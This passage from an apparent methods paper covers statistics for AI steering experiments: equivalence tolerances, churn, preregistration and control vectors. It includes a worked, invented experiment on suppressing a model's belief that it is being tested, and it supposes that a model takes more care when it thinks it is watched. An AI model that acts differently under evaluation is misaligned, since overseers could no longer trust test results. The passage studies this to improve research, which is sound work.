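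The formula covers only the error that comes from the choice of questions. Singh compared two compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ, that each use a small sample of text to decide how to compress a model. Drawing a new sample from the same collection changed which method scored higher in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark. On MMLU, scores varied 1.6 to 5.9 times as much between samples as expected from the choice of questions. Random control vectors and fine-tuning runs can introduce similar variation, which adding questions will not reduce.

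The questions must also be independent. A benchmark with 800 answers may contain only 40 scenarios, each repeated in several languages and with several random seeds. Its effective size is then closer to 40 than to 800.

Testing several benchmarks lowers the chance that all of them pass. With six independent benchmarks at 80% power each, an unchanged model would pass every test only 26% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 96% power per test, which takes about 4,900 questions on MMLU. The team can keep its 5% threshold if it will claim success only when every benchmark passes, but it needs to tighten the threshold if it will make a separate claim for each benchmark that passes.

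### Churn and net change

Gains and losses cancel in the net change in accuracy but not in churn. Across Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the median churn was 12% and the median net change was 2.2 points.

In one extreme case, the compressed model answered 198 geography questions from MMLU. Compression changed 17.17% of the answers from right to wrong and another 17.17% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore stayed the same and McNemar's test gave p = 1, even though about a third of the answers had switched. The case is not typical, because exact cancellation is more likely on a small test and the model was an early one with crude compression.

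An equivalence test on average accuracy measures only the net change, so two models can pass it and still know different things. For a benign-shift control, matching average accuracy is often enough, unless the target outcome depends on particular abilities. For example, an intervention that destroys a model's knowledge of chemistry and slightly improves its knowledge of history might match a control on MMLU as a whole, but differ from it on a test about dangerous chemicals for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.

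High churn between two arms may partly reflect sampling noise, so it does not prove that they damaged different abilities. The team can estimate this noise by running the control twice. Suppose the two control runs differ on 10% of questions. If the control and intervention differ on 11%, the extra churn is small. If they differ on 25%, the team should check whether the changes cluster in certain subjects.

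### Choosing the tolerance

The right tolerance for a benign-shift control depends on how much a loss of ability could change the target outcome. A team can estimate this by running the control at several strengths and plotting the target outcome against the benchmark score. Suppose random vectors raise the rate of harmful answers by 1.4 points for every benchmark point the model loses. With a tolerance of 2 points, the intervention could lower the benchmark score by 2 points more than the control does and still pass. That extra loss could account for 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 points of the apparent effect.

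If the chosen vector raises harmful answers by 12 points more than the control does, at least 9.2 points remain after allowing for this. If it raises them by 3 points, almost nothing remains, and a tolerance of 2 points is too loose. In general, if k is the change in the target outcome per benchmark point and the team can accept at most u points of unexplained effect, the tolerance should be

m = u / k

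In the example, the tolerance would have to be about 0.7 points to leave no more than 1 point unexplained. With 14% churn, an equivalence test at that tolerance would need about 24,500 questions, so the team may have to accept a looser tolerance and make a weaker claim.

The estimate of k is uncertain because the slope may come from a handful of control vectors and the relationship may not be linear. The upper end of its confidence interval is therefore safer to use than the best estimate. The earlier refusal example shows how much k matters. The random vector lowered the benchmark score by 2 points and the refusal rate by 6, or 3 points for each benchmark point. If that ratio held more generally, a tolerance of 2 benchmark points would leave 6 of the 19 points unexplained.

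When the purpose is to show that a model is still fit for use, the tolerance should be based on what its users need. A 2-point loss in arithmetic might be trivial for a chatbot and serious for accounting software.

A tolerance must also be small enough that a model can fail it. Gemma-2-2B scored only about 4 points above guessing on MMLU before steering, so it could have failed a 5-point tolerance only by chance.

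### What published work declares

Singh looked for declared tolerances in 17 claims that a compressed language model was as good as the original. The claims came from papers on compression methods, official descriptions of compressed models, and vendors' documentation. One did not meet the audit's inclusion rule, and none of the remaining 16 had declared a numerical tolerance in advance. Ten used only words, such as "negligible". The other six gave a measured result, such as the percentage of the original score that the compressed model kept. No source published the models' answers to individual questions on the tasks in its claim, so nobody else could run a paired test.

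Many of the experiments were nevertheless large enough. Singh could assess 11 of them against a 2-point tolerance, using typical churn rates because none of the sources reported their own. Ten had enough questions, and they still would under the corrected formula for equivalence. The exception was the original GPTQ paper, which had 1,838 questions and needed 2,010. Singh treated this case as unresolved because the requirement fell to 1,364 if churn was at the low end of the usual range. The corrected formula raises that low figure to about 1,890, so the test was probably too small by this standard, though the claim may still be true. The 16 sources are too few, and too narrowly selected, to show how common the practice is elsewhere.

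Several recent experiments show that declaring a tolerance is only the first step. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) examined LatentMAS, a system in which one language model passes its internal state to another instead of writing a message. The system's designers credited its better scores to the "latent thoughts" passed this way. As a control, Cheng and colleagues gave the receiving model the state from a different question, which was just as well-formed but had irrelevant content.

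On MedQA, replacing the transmitted state with zeros lowered the receiving model's accuracy by 14.7 points. Replacing it with the state from another question lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, with a 90% interval from −1.34 to 2.14. The model therefore seems to need some well-formed state, but not the one for the question it is answering. In a separate task that the receiver could not solve without the sender's information, accuracy fell from 100% to about 23–25% when the sender had only irrelevant information. This shows that the method can detect transmitted content.

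Before seeing the results, Cheng and colleagues set a tolerance of ±2.8 points, because LatentMAS reported an average gain of 2.8% over a version that communicates in text. The MedQA interval lies within this tolerance. The tolerance is clearly justified, and the team could not have adjusted it to fit the results, but it is as large as the entire disputed gain. The gains reported for the tasks and models in the audit ranged from −1.6 to 2.3 points, so even if the matching state produced all of the largest gain, its effect would fall within the tolerance. A tolerance of half the claimed gain would have tested the designers' explanation more strictly, but it would have needed about four times as much data, and the MedQA interval would not have fit within it.

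Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used a tolerance to choose how strongly to steer models that call software tools. They wanted to change how often a model made harmful calls without making it worse at legitimate ones. They accepted a steering strength only if accuracy on legitimate calls fell by no more than 5 points on a set of 86 cases.

This rule compares the observed drop with the limit and does not account for sampling error. Later results for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, show churn of about 5%. At that rate, 86 cases give a 90% interval of about 4 points either way. One of the accepted settings lowered accuracy by two cases, or 2.3 points, so its true loss could have been more than 6 points. Bonás and colleagues acknowledge that passing this check does not establish non-inferiority.

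When tested on 914 other cases, the chosen strengths changed accuracy by between −2.84 and +1.20 points. For Llama-3.1-8B steered away from harmful calls, 35 cases went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, a net loss of 2.5 points (90% interval about 1.3 to 3.7). The loss is real but within the 5-point limit. A rough rule is enough for choosing a setting if a larger test on new cases follows.

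The same paper also shows the problem with setting a tolerance late. Bonás and colleagues built some steering vectors from the model's own behaviour and others from that of a compressed copy, and wanted to know whether the two kinds worked equally well. After seeing the main results, they tested for equivalence within ±7 points at a reviewer's suggestion. All five comparisons passed.

In Ministral-3-8B, however, the vectors built from the model's own behaviour changed the rate of harmful calls by only about 6 points. A vector from the compressed copy would therefore have passed the ±7-point test even if it had no effect. The observed differences were at most 1.8 points, so the two kinds of vector may well be similar, but passing at ±7 adds little evidence for this. Bonás and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say that nobody had independently established that a 7-point difference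 is negligible.

Another approach is to report which effect sizes the data exclude. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied the effect of replacing a model that grades research proposals with a newer version. In two model families, the average score on a set of test proposals shifted by about 0.3 standard deviations. To test whether differences in factual knowledge caused the shift, the team gave both versions the same facts. This reduced the gap by 0.060 standard deviations, and the team reports that the data exclude an effect of 0.143 or more.

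That bound is the far end of the 90% interval, so it comes from the data, not from a judgement about what is negligible. It is useful as an estimate, because it shows that shared facts probably closed less than half of the gap. But calling the result "equivalent within 0.143" would be circular, because every dataset passes a test whose tolerance is set by its own interval. Readers have to decide whether an effect just below the bound would matter.

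A tolerance set in advance can still be loose. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares models' accuracy on the same kinds of logic puzzle in English and Korean, with a prespecified tolerance of ±10 points. Among the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, the differences ranged from −2.7 to +5.0 points, and the paper concludes that accuracy in the two languages is equivalent. It sensibly excludes the weakest models from this comparison, since a model that solves almost nothing in either language would pass automatically.

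DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the largest difference, solving 49.5% of the English puzzles and 44.5% of the Korean ones. If the 2,400 puzzles in each language are treated as independent, the 90% interval for the difference is roughly 2.6 to 7.4 points. The model is therefore significantly worse in Korean but within the 10-point tolerance, and whether its scores count as equivalent depends entirely on that tolerance. On the English puzzles, the best and third-best models in the study were 7.6 points apart, so they would count as equally good under the same tolerance.

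A tolerance can also be too close to the effect that a rival theory predicts. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that language models fail at long sequences of exact steps because of their architecture. On a rival account, the models only tend to produce reasoning of the wrong length, so training them on examples of the right length should help. They expected this training to produce a gain of at least 5 points if the rival account was correct, and less than 3 if their own was. The observed gain was 0.9 points.

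They state that they chose the 5-point threshold themselves and that the paper they cite for the rival account makes no numerical prediction about this training. They based the threshold on another condition in their study, which improved accuracy by 5.7 points on average but by as little as 3.6 in one model. If a team used 5 points as the tolerance in an equivalence test, a true gain of 4 points would fall within it, even though it is larger than the architectural account predicts and similar to some of the gains used to set the threshold. A tolerance of 3 points would test the architectural prediction.

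### What to write down in advance

A *preregistration* is a dated plan that the team can no longer change without leaving a trace. For an experiment with a benign-shift control, it should contain:

- the claim, the target outcome, the scale and the predicted direction of the specific effect;
- the intervention, the control, and the property on which the team will match them;
- how the team will choose the steering strength or training length, and on which data;
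- each capability benchmark, with its questions, prompts, sampling settings and rule for extracting answers;
- the tolerance for each benchmark, the reason for it, and whether the test is for non-inferiority or equivalence;
- the number of questions and runs, with the churn that the calculation assumes;
- what happens to unreadable answers, failed runs and ties;
- the correction for multiple tests;
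- the conclusion that will follow from each possible result, including an inconclusive one;
- any relevant results that the team has already seen.

The rules for failed runs and unreadable answers are easy to forget, but they can determine a close result. Cheng and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong. If any arm failed to finish on a random seed, they replaced that seed in every arm before looking at the results, so they could not drop only the runs that went badly.

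Ambiguous wording also leaves room for choices. Singh's audit plan set a tolerance of 2 points and also called for using a claim's own tolerance if its source stated one. None did, and Singh at first used each source's largest reported change instead, which raised the number of claims with too few questions from 1 of 12 to 5. After another ruling, the published count was 4 for ten days, until Singh decided that the reading was wrong and returned to 2 points for every claim. The final count was 1 of 11. A team can find such ambiguities early by writing the analysis code first and running it on invented data, including cases where an expected input is missing.

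Plans will still need changes. For each change, the team should record the date, the old and new versions, the reason, and whether anyone had already seen results the change could affect. If possible, the team should also report the result under the original plan. Zhang and Yang froze a separate plan for each of six stages and logged 17 amendments, each before seeing the outcome it concerned.

After Singh had seen the results, an independent check found that two software faults had left many comparisons out of the analysis. Correcting the faults enlarged the dataset by 44%. Keeping the faulty analysis would have been worse than changing it, so Singh made the corrections, disclosed that they came after the results were seen, and published both versions. The audit's main conclusions did not change.

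### When to leave the plan open

A rigid plan can do harm early in a project. A team that has just found a steering vector does not know which layer or strength to use, how much churn to expect, or whether its benchmarks are too hard for the model. If the team fixes its plan anyway, it may commit to a test that cannot answer its question.

A measure planned in advance may also miss what matters. Zhang and Yang had planned to measure the average difference between the scores of an old and a new grading model. For one pair, Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2, the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score and could hardly tell good ones from bad. Its average score was also 0.45 standard deviations higher, so a team that reported only the planned measure would have mistaken this failure for leniency.

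Preregistration also takes time, and a detailed plan can make a poorly chosen tolerance look justified. These are good reasons to explore freely at first, but they don't justify presenting an exploratory result as a confirmed one.

The usual compromise is to explore on one set of questions, then fix the plan and run it once on another. The second set must be new to both the team and the model. Bonás and colleagues kept their test scenarios out of the data used to build the vectors and choose their strength, but they had used them in earlier screening and had inspected some earlier results, so they do not describe the final test as an independent replication. A team that expects to need 2,998 questions for its equivalence test should set them aside before it starts exploring.

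## Reading the pattern of results

In an invented experiment, a team steers a model with a vector meant to suppress its belief that it is being tested, and counts how often the model breaks an explicit rule in 1,000 scenarios. As controls, the team runs the same scenarios with 20 random vectors, each scaled to disturb the model's answers to unrelated questions as much as the suppression vector does. The team also gives 3,000 benchmark questions to the unmodified model, the model steered with the suppression vector and the model steered with one of the random vectors. It fixed the steering strength, the predicted direction of the effect and a 2-point tolerance for capability loss in advance.

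| Condition | Rule-breaking | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4% | 80.0% |
| Control | 6% on average, 8% at most | 78.6% |
| Steered | 11% | 78.4% |

Steering raised rule-breaking by 7 points, but the control vectors raised it by 2 on average, so the specific effect is 5 points.

### Why the vector is the unit of comparison

Suppose the chosen vector is no different from the random ones. Each of the 21 vectors is then equally likely to cause the most rule-breaking, so the chosen vector has a 1 in 21 chance of coming top by luck, or p = 0.048. In general, if b of m control vectors have at least as large an effect as the chosen one,

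p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn against the more obvious formula, b/m. Here it would give p = 0, which no finite number of controls can justify. It also produces too many false positives. With 20 controls, b/m is 0.05 or less whenever the chosen vector ranks first or second, which happens by chance 2 times in 21 (9.5%).

Counting answers instead of vectors would give the team a far smaller p-value, but it would only show that the chosen vector differs from the average of these 20 random ones. The random vectors produced 20,000 answers with 6% rule-breaking, and a standard test comparing that rate with the chosen vector's 11% of 1,000 answers gives a p-value below one in a million. But random vectors also differ from one another. If one causes 4.5% rule-breaking and another 8%, the same test gives p = 0.001, although neither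 represents anything in particular. To show that the chosen vector is unusual, the team has to know how much random vectors vary, and it has only 20 of them from which to estimate that.

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this error inflating the units of analysis. In their example, researchers measure 10 people twice and look for a correlation. With one value per person, the correlation must reach 0.63 to be significant. If the researchers treat the 20 measurements as if they came from 20 people, the threshold drops to 0.44.

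The number of scenarios still affects how precisely the size of the effect can be estimated. With 1,000 scenarios, the 11% has a standard error of about 1 point, so the specific effect is probably between 3 and 7 points. More scenarios would narrow that range, but only testing more vectors could provide stronger evidence that the chosen one is unusual.

That evidence is thin so far. If a single control vector had reached 11%, p would have been 2/21, or 0.095. If the team had not predicted the direction, it would have to double the p-value and would need at least 39 control vectors to reach 0.05. Reaching 0.01 in the predicted direction requires at least 99 control vectors. The team should choose the number of vectors in advance, because adding them until the result becomes significant would raise the false-positive rate.

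Assuming that the effects of random vectors follow a normal distribution would give a smaller p-value from the same data. Makin and Orban de Xivry mention the Crawford t-test, designed for comparing one patient with a small control group. It calculates

t = (x − x̄) / (s √(1 + 1/m))

where x is the chosen vector's result, and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the controls. If s is 1 point, t is 4.9 and p is about 0.0001. However, the assumption is doubtful for steering, since the random vectors that Dong and colleagues strengthened tended to have either little effect or an extreme one. The ranking method does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

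### Two comparisons of capability

The steered model scored 1.6 points below the unmodified one. If 14% of answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error over 3,000 questions is 0.68 points, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is 1.6 + 1.645 × 0.68, or 2.7 points, which exceeds the 2-point tolerance. The steered model scored only 0.2 points below the control. At the same switching rate, the upper bound on that loss is 1.3 points, which is within the tolerance.

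Steering probably reduced benchmark accuracy, possibly by more than the tolerance, but the true loss could be as small as 0.5 points. The team therefore can't claim that the steered model is as capable as the original, or that it lost more than 2 points. The 11% may differ from the rate at full ability, as the dispute over controls with an equal performance cost showed.

Comparing the steered model with the control tests whether unequal damage could explain the specific effect. The steered model's loss was at most 1.3 points larger than the control's and at most 0.9 points smaller, so the two also pass an equivalence test. The control vectors raised rule-breaking by 2 points, and the one the team benchmarked lowered the score by 1.4. If that ratio holds generally, an extra loss of 1.3 points would account for about 1.9 points of rule-breaking, leaving about 3 of the 5 points unexplained.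 The ratio comes from only one vector, so the team should benchmark several more before relying on it.

The team could summarise its results like this: "Steering raised rule-breaking by 5 points more than random vectors did (highest of 21, p = 0.048). Unequal loss of general capability probably doesn't explain all of this difference. The steered model may have lost more than 2 benchmark points compared with the original." The team would need further controls, such as vectors for other concepts, to attribute the 5 points to a suppressed belief about testing.

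### The wording each pattern permits

The table covers the main combinations of results. It applies when the control disturbed the model by the intended amount and the experiment detected a known effect. "Extra capability loss" means the loss under the intervention beyond the loss under the control.

| Target outcome under the intervention | Target outcome under the control | Extra capability loss | Wording the results permit |
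|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed significantly less, or not at all | Within the tolerance | The intervention had a specific effect, and unequal capability loss is unlikely to explain all of it. |
| Changed | Changed significantly less, or not at all | Inconclusive | The intervention had a larger effect than the control, but greater capability loss may explain the difference. |
| Changed | Changed significantly less, or not at all | Above the tolerance | The intervention had a larger effect and did more damage. The experiment cannot separate the two. |
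| Changed | No significant difference from the intervention | Any | The effect is indistinguishable from that of the control. |
| Changed | Equivalent to the intervention | Within the tolerance | Any difference from the control's effect is smaller than the stated tolerance. |
| Changed | Changed significantly more | Any | The intervention had a smaller effect than the control, which may have been too harsh. |
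| No clear change | No clear change | Within the tolerance | The experiment found no effect. The data exclude a specific effect larger than the stated bound. |
| No clear change | No clear change | Inconclusive or above the tolerance | The experiment found no effect, but capability loss may have hidden one. |
| No clear change | Changed significantly more | Within the tolerance | The intervention may have offset a change that general disturbance would otherwise have caused. |

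"Indistinguishable from the control" is close to the wording that Yang and colleagues recommend for their null results.

An equivalence test can give different results for different models. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, and measured sensitivity by how steeply the share of "Yes" answers rises with the evidence for acting. This slope did not change significantly in any of the four. The equivalence test showed that any change was smaller than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, but it was inconclusive for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Mistral's slope fell by 0.17 from 0.59, so it is accurate to report no significant change for that model, but not to call its sensitivity unchanged.

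### A significant result beside a non-significant one

Suppose a team uses a single control vector and 1,000 scenarios per arm. Rule-breaking is 4% in the unmodified model, 5.5% under the control and 6.5% under the intervention. If the team treats the arms as independent samples, the intervention's increase is significant (p = 0.01) and the control's is not (p = 0.11). These results don't show that only the intervention vector has an effect, because the two vectors differ by 1 percentage point and a direct test of that difference gives p = 0.35.

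Most researchers know that p-values of 0.048 and 0.052 are practically the same. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that even p-values that seem to support opposite conclusions may not differ meaningfully. P-values of 0.005 and 0.2 correspond to effects 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. Gelman (2016), in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, completes the calculation for two independent experiments with equal standard errors. The effects differ by 1.5 standard errors, and the standard error of that difference is 1.4 times that of each effect, so chance could easily explain it.

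With this error, a weaker control makes an intervention look more specific. A team that runs its control on 200 scenarios to save money is less likely to find a significant control effect. As Makin and Orban de Xivry explain, the remedy is to test the difference between the two effects directly.

Two significant results can also mislead, because the effects may differ in size. In the study of pain treatment, four of the five demographic effects had a counterpart under a benign edit. That count does not show that the four were similar in size to their counterparts, or that the fifth was larger than its control.

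### Testing many outcomes

If the team in the invented experiment had also counted lies, sabotage and four other kinds of misbehaviour, it would have run seven tests. With a 5% threshold and independent tests, the chance of getting at least one significant result by luck would be 30%. Makin and Orban de Xivry give the same figure for an experiment with three factors, because analysing all the factors and their interactions takes seven tests.

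The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.007 for seven outcomes. Twenty control vectors can never produce a p-value that small; the team would need at least 139. Phipson and Smyth show that using b/m instead produces false positives, because b/m can be zero and a p-value of zero passes any correction. If geneticists test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even when none of them matters.

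A solution that needs no extra vectors is to rank each vector by its most extreme result. For each outcome, the team expresses each vector's rate as a number of standard deviations above the average of all 21 vectors. It then ranks the vectors by their highest value across the seven outcomes. If the chosen vector comes first, p is 1/21 for the claim that it raises at least one kind of misbehaviour, but the test gives weaker evidence about which kind.

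A result that survives correction for multiple tests still needs to be compared with the control. Dong and colleagues corrected their results for 16 steered models with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The result for Gemma-3-27b remained significant, but its fitted shift was close to zero, and one of the control vectors shifted the model about ten times as much.

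Makin and Orban de Xivry's best-known example is a brain scan of a dead salmon. The scan showed significant activity during a task about other people's emotions, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of locations they had tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking for similar artefacts in methods that explain neural networks by applying the same method to a network with the same architecture but random weights. If a method for finding test-recognition vectors works as well in the random network, its success in the trained one is poor evidence that the model has learned to recognise tests. The paper describes this control as a low bar. The random network also can't replace control vectors in the rule-breaking experiment, because it cannot follow rules.

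### Choosing the strength on the test data

Suppose the team had tried ten steering strengths on its 1,000 scenarios and reported the one with the most rule-breaking. If all ten had the same true effect, with independent errors of about 1 point, the highest result would overstate that effect by 1.5 points on average. The actual bias would be smaller because all ten strengths would be tested on the same scenarios, so their errors would tend to go in the same direction.

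The capability estimate can be biased too. A team that picks the strongest steering with a benchmark loss under 2 points tends to pick a strength whose loss the benchmark happened to understate. A fresh set of questions would probably show a larger loss.

The main steering analysis by Dong and colleagues was open to both biases because they chose each model's steering strength and measured its effects on the same examples. They also ran a check over 20 random splits, choosing the strength on one half of the data and measuring its effects on the other, which gives an idea of the size of the first bias. In Mistral-Small-24B, the criterion fell by 0.53 in both analyses. In phi-4, the shift went from −0.03 in the original analysis to a typical value of −0.01 on new examples, ranging from about −0.06 to +0.11 across splits. The first bias was therefore negligible for Mistral's large effect, but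 phi-4's small effect did not hold up on new examples.

Choosing the steering strength on separate data need not take many examples. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, then measured accuracy on the remaining examples. Accuracy fell in one of 25 model-benchmark combinations, compared with 12 when they always steered towards acting.

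Selecting the scenarios can cause a similar error, which Makin and Orban de Xivry call circular analysis. Suppose an unmodified model has a 4% chance of breaking the rule in every scenario. A team runs all 1,000 scenarios once and keeps the roughly 960 in which the model obeyed. If it reruns these with no intervention, the model will break the rule in about 4% of them, an apparent rise from zero. A control vector with no effect would show the same rise, so comparing the intervention with the control is still fair. A team that needs to select scenarios can use one run to choose them and a separate run to measure the unmodified model's rate.

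### Adjusting for capability

When an intervention reduces capability, correcting for this statistically, for example by adding the benchmark score to a regression, can distort the estimated effect because the intervention has itself affected the score. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn about this in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, and note that dropping or selecting data based on such variables can also cause distortion. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, discuss the broader problem of variables that move a regression coefficient away from the effect it is supposed to represent.

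If a model takes more care when it believes it is being tested, suppressing that belief will lower its benchmark score, and this loss is part of the mechanism's effect. Suppose the steered model loses 3 more benchmark points than the control, 2 through carelessness and 1 through general damage, and each lost point is associated with 1.4 more points of rule-breaking. Adjusting for all 3 points subtracts 4.2 points from a specific effect of 5 and leaves 0.8. The adjustment should cover only the point lost through general damage, which would leave 3.6. However, the benchmark score alone can't show how many of the 3 points came from each cause.

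Strengthening the control until it causes the same capability loss as the intervention has a similar drawback. If part of the intervention's loss comes from the mechanism, the strengthened control does more general damage than the intervention, which makes the specific effect look too small. The team can report comparisons with two controls, one matched on general disturbance and one matched on capability loss. If the chosen vector causes more rule-breaking than both controls, the conclusion doesn't depend on how much of the loss comes from the mechanism.

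Dropping data can create the same bias without any regression. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which American election officials received emails asking about voter identification laws. They answered 70.5% of emails signed with a white, non-Latino name and 64.8% of those signed with a Latino name. The researchers also compared the friendliness of the replies, which leaves out the unanswered emails. But some officials may reply only to white names, and may do so curtly. Replies to white names would then be curt more often, even if every official who answers both groups treats them equally.

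Experimenters who score only a steered model's coherent answers risk the same mistake. Suppose a model breaks the rule in 2% of 900 easy scenarios and 40% of 100 hard ones, for an overall rate of 5.8%. If steering turns half of the answers to the hard scenarios into nonsense and changes nothing else, the rate among the 950 coherent answers is 4.0%, so steering seems to have made the model more obedient. The team should report the 50 incoherent answers separately and calculate the rate twice, counting all of them as violations and then none. The range, 3.8% to 8.8%, includes the original 5.8%, so the team cannot tell from these data whether steering changed the model's tendency to break rules.

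It is safe to adjust for something the intervention could not have changed. For example, the team can measure the difficulty of each scenario with the unmodified model and compare the arms among scenarios of similar difficulty. In experiments on people, asking a question before the treatment may change how they respond to it, a problem that Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Tests of language models largely avoid this problem, because a team can ask its questions in a separate conversation that the model under test never sees. The problem would return if the team asked a model whether it believes it is being tested and then continued in the same conversation.
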